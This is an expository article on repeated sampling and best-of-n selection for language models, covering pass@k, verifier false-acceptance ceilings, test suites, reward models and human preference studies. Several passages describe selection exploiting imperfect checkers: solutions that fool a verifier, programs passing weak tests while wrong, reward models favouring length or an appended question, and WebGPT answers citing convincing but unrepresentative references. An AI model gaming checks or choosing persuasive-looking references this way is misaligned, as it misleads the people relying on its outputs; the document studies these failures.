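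Some turnover is due to chance. If two identical models each have a 1/k chance of solving a problem on any attempt, then almost half the time exactly one of them will solve it within k attempts. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 against 175. It could easily explain the result for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, which gained 16 problems and lost 23.

Wu and colleagues also found tasks where training did extend coverage. In three kinds of puzzle, ProRL still had a higher pass rate than its base model at the largest number of samples they plotted. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, although both models reached 100% with 2,048 samples. Solving a problem in one attempt instead of dozens saves a lot of computation, even when coverage doesn't increase.

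Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. A base model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and this happens more often as it makes more attempts. They therefore count an attempt as correct only if its answer is right and another language model judges its reasoning sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

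Guessing probably accounts for part of the base models' advantage in mathematics. It is a weaker explanation for programming, where Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. They also read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. This sample is small, but a language model that judges reasoning can make mistakes too.

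Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a way to increase coverage. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this process three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models.

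Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but the change varied widely. Pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, but fell from 73.6% to 55.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems. The direction of the change seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

The gains from the new method are consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's solutions raised coverage at every k they tested. In both cases, the model received information that its own samples did not contain. Some of Cai and colleagues' starting scores are surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. If something in the test setup held the base models back, part of the improvement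 may come from adapting to that setup.

Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of 538 cases that the base models left unsolved became solvable. But 256 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and one with a success rate of 1% has an 8% chance. In many of the 226 cases, the base model may therefore have already been able to solve the problem on rare occasions.

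## Pass rates when the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers, including test suites, reward models and language models that act as judges, accept some wrong answers. Drawing more samples raises coverage, but it also produces more wrong answers that the checker might accept, so the accuracy of the selected answer can stay far below coverage.

### The ceiling on accepted answers

Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p. The checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and a program keeps drawing answers until the checker accepts one. Each draw produces an accepted correct answer with probability p·t and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)·f. Rejected draws don't affect later ones, so:

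accuracy of the accepted answer = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Allowing more attempts makes the checker more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. The table shows the accuracy for a checker that accepts every correct answer (t = 1).

| False acceptance rate f | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
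|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 71% | 34% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 91% |

With a false acceptance rate of f = 0.1 and a success rate of p = 0.01, coverage is 63% at 100 attempts and approaches 100% with more, but the accepted answer is correct only 9% of the time. A checker is useful on a hard problem only if its false acceptance rate is well below the model's success rate.

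The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. With t = 1 and f = 0.1, odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99.

A reward model gives graded scores, so it has no fixed acceptance rates. Best-of-n works like a checker whose cutoff rises with n. More samples therefore help if the share of correct answers rises toward the top of the ranking, and hurt if it falls.

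### The first verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, measured this with a trained verifier. They created GSM8K for the purpose, with about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The training had three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems for two passes.
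2. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem from this model and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct.
3. They trained a second model on these labels for one pass. After every token of a solution, it estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

The first stage of training stopped after two passes. Further training kept improving single-sample accuracy, but the model became overconfident and its 100 samples covered fewer of the possible solutions.

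With 100 solutions per test problem, a 6-billion-parameter model and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate this with a 30-fold increase in model size, but writing and scoring 100 solutions with the 6-billion-parameter models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one with the larger model.

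The 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy rose until it had about 400 solutions to choose from, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". This explanation fits the pattern of errors among the highest scores, but they did not examine the high-scoring solutions to confirm it. The verifier had also trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so it had seen few of the rarer mistakes that appear among thousands of solutions.

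Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier. They infer that the verifier may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly, which suggests why it could give wrong solutions high scores.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) reports higher accuracy when the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer than when only the top-ranked solution is used. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. A single overrated solution can't win the vote unless other high-scoring solutions reach the same answer.

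### Votes and reward models at 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues tested three selection methods on their GSM8K and MATH samples. The first was a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. The second was best-of-n with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The third was a vote that weighted each answer by its reward score.

All three methods stopped improving at around 100 samples according to the main text, or at several hundred according to the abstract. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH rose by 15.5 percentage points, while the best of the three methods improved from 40.5% to 41.4%.

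A majority vote levels off because, as n grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most common one. If the correct answer to a problem appears in 30% of samples and no wrong answer appears in more than 20%, a large vote almost always succeeds. It almost always fails if one wrong answer appears in 40% of samples, and a single sample, which is correct 30% of the time, would do better. The rare correct answers that raise coverage at large n have no effect on the vote's accuracy.

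A reward model could in principle find those rare answers. On GSM8K, at least, most of the correct answers that were checked came from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses, so a better verifier would have had something to detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the 8-billion-parameter model had reached the listed answer, and found valid reasoning in 96. Three of the other nine belonged to the problem with the wrong answer key. Even on problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 of the 12 solutions with a correct key were sound.

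### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Test suites also accept wrong programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often this happens on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and treated HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions by other researchers with many more tests, as the truth. A false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. They generated at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

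In one HumanEval task, the program has to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed an extended test with decimals.

Programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong even after passing the original tests. This limits how far a weak model can catch up through repeated attempts, because its accuracy with unlimited attempts is the share of its accepted programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, that share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of attempts would have let them match it. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks analysed and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks.

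Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The ceiling formula predicts much the same pattern without that assumption. If every model's wrong programs pass 10% of the time, a model with p = 0.8 reaches 98% accuracy among accepted programs, and a model with p = 0.4 reaches 87%.

### The best number of attempts when mistakes are costly

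A wrong program that passes its tests can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a value of 1 to accepting a correct program, a penalty between 0 and 8 to accepting a wrong one, and a value of 0 to accepting none. They stopped sampling at the first program that passed, or after K attempts.

With a cost of 4, the best K was at most 5 for all four models plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the cost was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all. At low costs, the best K varied a good deal. It was much higher for Code Llama than for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the researchers found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

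It may seem odd that extra attempts can hurt, since the accuracy of an accepted program on any one task doesn't depend on K. The reason is that the tasks still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on their measurements of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results for each attempt, as a share of all tasks:

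| Attempt | Accepts a correct program | Accepts a wrong program | Net value if a wrong program costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | +0.449 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | +0.023 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | −0.011 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | −0.010 |

The best number of attempts, K, is 2 when the penalty for a wrong program is 1. It falls to 1 when the penalty is 2 and to 0 when the penalty is 10. With no penalty, every further attempt helps, but accuracy never exceeds 72%, even as coverage approaches 100%.

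These values of K are also low because the developer doesn't know which tasks are hard. In this model, an attempt is worth making if the penalty for a wrong program is below about 27 on an easy task, or below 0.6 on a hard one. A developer who could recognize hard tasks in advance would skip them and keep trying on the easy ones.

HumanEval and MBPP consist of small exercises, and the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers more realistic work by newer models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues, screened by people for quality, from open-source Python projects. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review patches that passed the benchmark's automated tests, and the maintainers judged many of them not good enough to merge. Maintainers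 can reject a patch for reasons other than bugs, so their review is a stricter standard than extended tests.

### How much of the gap stronger verifiers close

Selectors have improved since the early experiments. One way to compare them is by the share of the possible gain that they capture:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy of the selected answer − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) compared several selectors on 100 answers per question from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The questions came from MATH-500 and three sets of exam-style questions in science and other subjects. On average, the first sample was correct 68.4% of the time and coverage was 91.9%. If selectors are scored by how much of that gap they close, a random pick scores 0% and a perfect selector scores 100%.

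| Selector | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | 66.9% | −6% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Multi-agent verification (a panel of model judges) | 71.6% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver (weighted combination of verifiers) | 87.7% | 82% |

Weaver, the paper's own method, converts the scores of 33 reward models and model judges into votes to accept or reject, then discards the least reliable verifiers. For each remaining verifier, it estimates the rates t and f at which the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers, mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. It needs correctness labels for only 1% of the questions, to estimate how often answers are right overall. If the verifiers' errors are independent, each vote to accept multiplies the odds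 that an answer is correct by that verifier's t/f.

Requiring several checkers to accept an answer raises the ceiling on the pass rate substantially if their errors are independent. Suppose 1% of samples are correct, and each checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The ceiling is 9% with one checker, 50% with two and 91% with three. Real checkers share many of their errors, especially on hard questions, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added checker helped less than the one before.

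The 82% may also be hard to reproduce in ordinary use. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored fitting Weaver separately to groups of questions with similar observed success rates. A user without an answer key couldn't measure those rates. They also report that Weaver did poorly on AIMO 2024, a very hard mathematics set, because few of the answers were correct.

In its developers' own tests, the panel of judges improved more with additional samples than majority voting did in every subject area (*Multi-Agent Verification*, 2025). The tests used up to 16 answers from four different models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, however, found the panel slightly less accurate than a majority vote, so its advantage seems to depend on the models and questions used.

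### Judging long tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested model judges on longer work. In its two benchmarks, TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a model types commands into a computer's terminal to configure software, process data or fix code. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, attempted each task 32 times. Each judge then read the records of the attempts, scored them one at a time and picked the one with the highest score.

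| Selector | Success rate, TBLite | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Share of gap closed, TBLite | Share of gap closed, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Random pick | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2, the strongest judge, still missed 35% to 47% of the possible gain. Most of the improvement on TBLite came within the first eight attempts, while improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1 continued up to 32 attempts.

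On one task, a high false acceptance rate made Qwen3.5-9B's selection no better than a random choice. Only one of the 32 attempts succeeded, but Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successful, and its pick was right 3% of the time. GLM-5.2 picked the successful attempt every time.

A strong judge doesn't necessarily make a weak model worth sampling. GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% of TBLite tasks itself in one attempt, but only 64.6% by choosing among the smaller model's 32 attempts. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 62.3% against 44.0%. Suvarna and colleagues note that their judges only read the records. A judge that ran its own tests might do better.

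### Written checks and their cost

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about an answer before giving a verdict. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) explains that such a verifier can check each answer several times, so a developer can use computation for more checks as well as more answers. If a check is about as long as an answer, generating 8 answers and checking each one 7 times takes about as much computation as generating 64 answers for a majority vote. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of answers therefore makes generative verification look better than it is.

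According to *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), verifiers that output only a score are more practical and efficient at realistic budgets. Checking answers as they arrive can also reduce computation. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter verifier that scores two answers first and requests more only if it judges both to be wrong. This method was more accurate than a majority vote when few answers were allowed, and about as accurate with fewer tokens when more were allowed. With a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, it reached 77% accuracy using three-quarters as many tokens as the majority vote.

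Verifiers trained for a narrow task can come much closer to coverage. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests one on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The test used 3,483 puzzles whose 32 samples included both correct and incorrect solutions. Majority voting chose a wrong solution on 24.7% of them, and the trained verifier did so on 3.1%. But a few lines of code can check a Countdown solution exactly, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that lack such a check.

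### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Studies often summarize a checker by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports values from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It describes this gap as relatively small, but finds that the smaller open models accept flawed proofs substantially more often.

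That second finding matters more for repeated sampling. A checker with t = 0.877 and f = 0.123 has the same balanced accuracy, 87.7%, as a stricter one with t = 0.764 and f = 0.01. At p = 0.01, the ceiling is 7% with the first checker and 44% with the second. The second needs about 57 attempts on average to accept an answer, compared with about 8 for the first. If sampling takes little compute, a developer should usually prefer a checker that rejects some good answers to one that accepts many bad ones.

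Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, can mislead in a different way, because it depends on p. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a software patch would pass its tests, with a precision of 77.6%, a recall (t) of 71.4% and an accuracy of 71.6%. If these figures refer to working patches, about 58% of the patches in the evaluation worked, and the model accepted about 28% of the failing ones. On an issue where only 10% of patches work, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of 22%.

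### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. SWE-bench Verified was screened to remove problems with such tests, but many remained. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. They make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, and the best models at the time left about 19% unsolved.

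Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI later reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, and found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because they were too strict, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

False rejections do less damage than false acceptances if the tests reject correct work at random. With f = 0, an accepted answer is still always right, and the only effect is that finding one takes longer, 1/(p·t) attempts on average. Real tests, however, tend to reject the same solutions every time. For example, some CodeContests problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Brown and colleagues compare repeated sampling on such problems to "rolling the dice", because a correct program must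 also happen to produce the expected output. Measured coverage then understates how many problems the model can solve in a few attempts, and part of its later rise comes from matching the tests by chance.

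## Human preference for the selected answer

The most direct way to test whether best-of-n sampling has improved a summary or a piece of advice is to show people the selected answer beside another and ask which they prefer. OpenAI ran this kind of experiment on summaries in 2020 and on WebGPT's answers in 2021. In the WebGPT experiment, people preferred the selected answer much less often than the selector's ranking would suggest. Errors by the selector caused most of that gap, and disagreement among the judges some of it.

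### Summaries selected from up to 2,048 samples

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on summaries written by the posters themselves. They kept the summary that a selector scored highest and had paid labelers judge the quality of the winners. Elsewhere, the paper usually measures quality by the share of summaries that labelers prefer to the human-written one.

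The four selectors were ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference, and three reward models trained on labelers' comparisons. One reward model had 6.7 billion parameters, another had 1.3 billion, and the third was an earlier 1.3-billion version trained on about three-quarters as much data. With ROUGE as the selector, the labelers' preference peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell much faster. ROUGE did worse even though it had the advantage of a human-written summary to compare with, which wouldn't exist for a new post.

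The researchers also measured how often each selector agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in each pair came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter base model, so these agreement rates are directly relevant to the best-of-n experiment.

| Selector | Agreement with a labeler (± 1 standard error) | Estimated correlation with labelers' shared view |
|---|---|---|
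| ROUGE | 57.7% ± 1.3 | 0.32 |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 0.64 |
| Another labeler | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 0.74 |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 0.82 |

The last column estimates the selector correlation ρ from the agreement rates. If two sets of scores are jointly normal with correlation r, they rank a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so 68.6% agreement between two labelers means r = 0.55. If each labeler's opinion is a shared view plus independent noise, one labeler's correlation with the shared view is √0.55, or 0.74. Dividing a selector's correlation with a single labeler by 0.74 corrects for the labeler's noise and gives the estimate of ρ.

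On these estimates, selecting by ROUGE should give about half the gain of the smaller reward model at any n. That would explain a lower curve, but a constant ρ can't produce a peak. A likely reason is that ROUGE stops being informative once the summaries are good. On pairs of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, ROUGE agreed with labelers 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, while the larger reward model still agreed 62.3% of the time. Those pairs were not best-of-n winners, but Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers found best-of-n and reinforcement learning similar in quality at the same average reward, so the top-ranked samples are probably about as hard to tell apart.

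The reward models also made odd errors. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary, the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. Best-of-n with the smaller model would tend to pick any sample that ended this way.

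Another graph in the same paper shows preference rising and then falling, until the reward model's scores are negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. This graph describes reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model, though it is easy to mistake for a best-of-n result. The paper includes samples from a model in that experiment with a KL divergence of 250, while best-of-2,048 reaches only 6.6 nats, so the collapse in the graph happened far outside the range of the best-of-n experiment.

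### WebGPT's best-of-64

In the WebGPT experiment, Nakano and colleagues compared best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning with the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned to browse by imitating people. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the baseline 68% of the time, and they preferred answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning to the baseline's 58% of the time.

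Measuring a win rate precisely in such a test takes a lot of labeling time. Labelers spent about ten minutes on each comparison because they read both answers and their references, and for some comparisons they also rated the sources and marked how well each claim was supported. Estimating a win rate near 68% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 540 comparisons, or 90 hours of work.

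On the Bradley–Terry scale, a win rate of 68% corresponds to a difference of log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75 points, and the 58% for reinforcement learning corresponds to 0.32 points. The researchers found that doubling the answering model's parameter count raised its score by roughly 0.09 points, though this trend was noisy and they measured it with a reward model. Going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters is nearly eight doublings, which adds about 0.7 points. Choosing the best of 64 answers thus improved answer quality about as much as making the model 230 times larger.

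The conversion also suggests how the model would have done without selection. Best-of-64 won 56% of comparisons with answers written by people, a difference of 0.24 points. Subtracting its 0.75-point advantage over a single sample leaves −0.51, so a single sample would win about 37% of these comparisons. This assumes that differences add across comparisons, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model.

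Converting an average win rate to log-odds tends to understate the average gain. If selection added nothing on half the questions and 2 log-odds points on the other half, the average gain would be 1 point. The win rates would be 50% and 88%, which average 69%, and a 69% win rate converts to only 0.8 points.

Best-of-64 used 64 times as many samples per question as reinforcement learning, so the comparison was unequal. Nakano and colleagues suggest other reasons for its lead. Browsing is unpredictable, so with 64 attempts the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model then scores what it found in hindsight. Most of the reward model's training data came from imitation-trained models, with or without best-of-n, which may have made its scores more reliable for best-of-n. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Both raise the same imperfect score, and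 reinforcement learning makes the samples less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

The result also depended on the baseline, since either method would have looked better against a poorly tuned one. Before the comparison, the researchers adjusted the imitation-trained model's sampling temperature and the number of passes through its training data. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between that model and reinforcement learning.

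### Samples or a larger model

A developer with a fixed amount of computation per question can spend it on a larger model or on more samples. Nakano and colleagues varied both and found that some selection was generally worth its cost, but not too much. They chose three efficient combinations for their main evaluations:

| Parameters | Samples per question | Parameters × samples, relative to the first row |
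|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 68 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 3,700 |

The last column roughly measures the compute used to generate the answers. It rises 3,700-fold from the first row to the last, with a factor of 230 from the larger model and 16 from the additional samples. The efficient number of samples thus grew roughly with the cube root of compute.

The researchers used their second reward model, rather than human judges, for the comparisons behind this table. That model had predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The selector also grew with the answering model, so larger models may have been able to use more samples partly because they had better selectors.

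### From 98.5% to 68%

Human judges prefer the best-of-64 answer to a single sample in 68% of comparisons. If the selector's own scores decided the comparisons, the best-of-64 answer would win 64/65 of them, or 98.5%. Ignoring noise among the judges, a selector that matched human preferences perfectly would need only about two samples to win 68% of the time.

The selector's errors lower the win rate, and judges lower it further by sometimes picking the worse of two answers. In the WebGPT project, two labelers agreed on 73% of comparisons. If one called a tie and the other picked an answer, that counted as half an agreement.

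With normally distributed quality and scores, both effects fit into one approximate formula:

win rate ≈ Φ( ρ·E_n / √(2 − ρ²·(1 − v_n) + ν) )

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value, v_n is the variance of the largest of n standard normal draws (about 0.2 for n = 64), and ν is the variance of the noise in a judge's comparison, in units of σ². Labeler agreement of 73% gives ν = 1.02. The formula then gives these win rates for best-of-64:

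| Selector correlation ρ | Judges who always agree | Judges who agree 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 76% |
| 0.34 | 72% | 68% |

If the selector were perfect, judges this noisy would still prefer the selected answer 94% of the time. The figure drops to 68% when ρ is about 0.34, so most of the loss comes from the selector. The 73% agreement rate may be too high here, because WebGPT's comparison data included answers from models of different sizes, which are probably easier to tell apart than two answers from the same model. If labelers agreed on only 65% of same-model pairs, a perfect selector would win 89% of the time and the estimate of ρ would rise to 0.41, so most of the loss would still come from the selector.

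The correlation of 0.34 is much lower than the 0.64 and 0.82 estimated for the two summary reward models. Long answers with references are probably harder to score than summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and WebGPT's reward models were trained on about 16,000 comparisons, while the summary dataset contained almost 65,000. The summary estimates also describe typical pairs, whereas the WebGPT estimate describes the highest-scoring answer out of 64, where a reward model's errors may be larger.

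Some of the noise among judges reflects real disagreement about what makes an answer good. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly claimed she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers picked this case because it was difficult, but they agreed with one another on only 73% (± 4) of comparisons between summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

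A single judge's choice is thus only a noisy sign of which answer most people would prefer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes this point about a related task, in which a labeler may reject every response. The paper states that the label for an acceptable response would ideally reflect average preference across many labelers, but the data record only one person's choice. The option to reject every response also provides information about whether an answer is acceptable, which a win rate does not measure, since the best of 64 answers can beat a typical sample and still be one that nobody would want to use.

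Asking several people to judge each pair of answers reduces the noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. A win rate based on majority votes will therefore usually be higher than one based on single judgements of the same answers.

### Length and other features that win comparisons

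Selection can also raise the win rate by favoring features that judges like but that don't make the answer more useful. Length is the feature most often suspected. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people and the reward models to compare the versions. When the improved version was longer, the larger reward model scored it higher in 89.2% of cases, and people preferred it in 88.6%. When it was shorter, the reward model scored it higher in only 66.0% of cases, while people preferred it in 76.2%, so the reward model missed many improvements that shortened the summary.

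The effect on best-of-n depends on the samples. On pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, the larger reward model scored the longer summary higher 54.3% of the time, and labelers preferred it 54.4% of the time. On pairs from a 6.7-billion-parameter base model, the rates were 60.3% for the reward model and 56.9% for labelers. By the arcsine formula above, 60.3% corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 between score and length. The highest-scoring of 64 summaries would then be about three-quarters of a standard deviation longer than the average sample.

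To correct for length in their reinforcement-learning results, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from the identity of the two models and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, and the larger model still won about 65% of comparisons. The same correction would work for best-of-n, but it can overcorrect because a longer summary often covers more of the post, which readers may want.

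References create a similar problem in WebGPT. Labelers judged whether the references or common knowledge supported each claim, without researching the facts independently, and subtle fabrications were hard for them to spot. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for choosing references that look convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. A reward model trained on such judgements can favor the same kind of references when it selects the best of 64 answers, and labelers who apply the same criteria to the selected answer won't detect the problem.

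Sometimes the pool contains few good alternatives. In a sample of 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?", 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The answer with the highest reward score said that there is no standard wedding, but it was referring only to American weddings. A larger n could help only if the model sometimes wrote a broader answer and the reward model scored it higher.

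### Model judges and later experiments

Both OpenAI experiments used GPT-3 models, so their percentages may not hold for current systems. Later tests have often replaced the human judges with models, which makes it practical to test many values of n but measures the judging models' preferences rather than human preferences.

"Direct Preference Optimization" (2023), which introduced a method for training a language model directly on comparisons, used best-of-n as a baseline. It tested n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 on chatbot dialogue and Reddit summaries, and the win rate levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples. For every value of n, GPT-4 compared the selected answers with human-written summaries or with the responses that people had preferred in an existing dialogue dataset.

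Further samples may still help even if the measured win rate levels off at this point. In the WebGPT calculation with ρ = 0.34, doubling n from 64 to 128 raises the win rate from 68% to just under 70%. A test with 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so it could easily miss a gain of that size.

The same researchers compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on other pairs of methods, but not on best-of-n. In one test, GPT-4 and people chose between summaries from a supervised model and summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. People preferred the supervised model's summary 43% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 27% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 32% when the prompt also asked for conciseness. With the first prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. GPT-4 agreed with people on 77% to 79% of individual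 pairs, but its win rates for the supervised model were 11 to 16 points lower than theirs because most of the disagreements went in the same direction.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses two reward models as judges to compare several ways of choosing which pairs of answers to label when training a reward model. Each reward model trained this way picks the best of eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 held-out prompts, and scores are averaged over 50 runs. The paper reports each improvement as a percentage of the competing method's gain over a random pick. This is a sensible way to compare selectors, but a large percentage of a small gain may be too little for a reader to notice.

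In *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator to predict how likely a reader is to click on an ad within a chatbot's reply, and used it to pick the best of several generated ads. The training labels came from simulated readers with different personalities, because no public click records exist for such ads. Five human annotators then compared pairs of ads without knowing which one the evaluator favoured. They agreed with the evaluator in 86% of individual judgements. When the evaluator was most confident, the majority of annotators agreed with it 96% of the time.

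These percentages are much higher than WebGPT's 68%, but they are rates of agreement with the evaluator, whereas WebGPT's figure is a win rate over a single random sample. Agreement is easiest to reach on pairs of clearly unequal quality. Majority voting also raises the 96%, which leaves out the less certain cases. Turner-Smith and colleagues had no click data, so their test doesn't show whether readers would click on the selected ads more often.

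## How much one choice among k options can add

Someone who asks a chatbot for four drafts of a letter and sends the best one is running best-of-4 with a person as the selector. If true quality and the chooser's impressions are jointly normal, the result for a noisy selector applies to people as well:

expected quality of the pick = μ + ρ·σ·E_k

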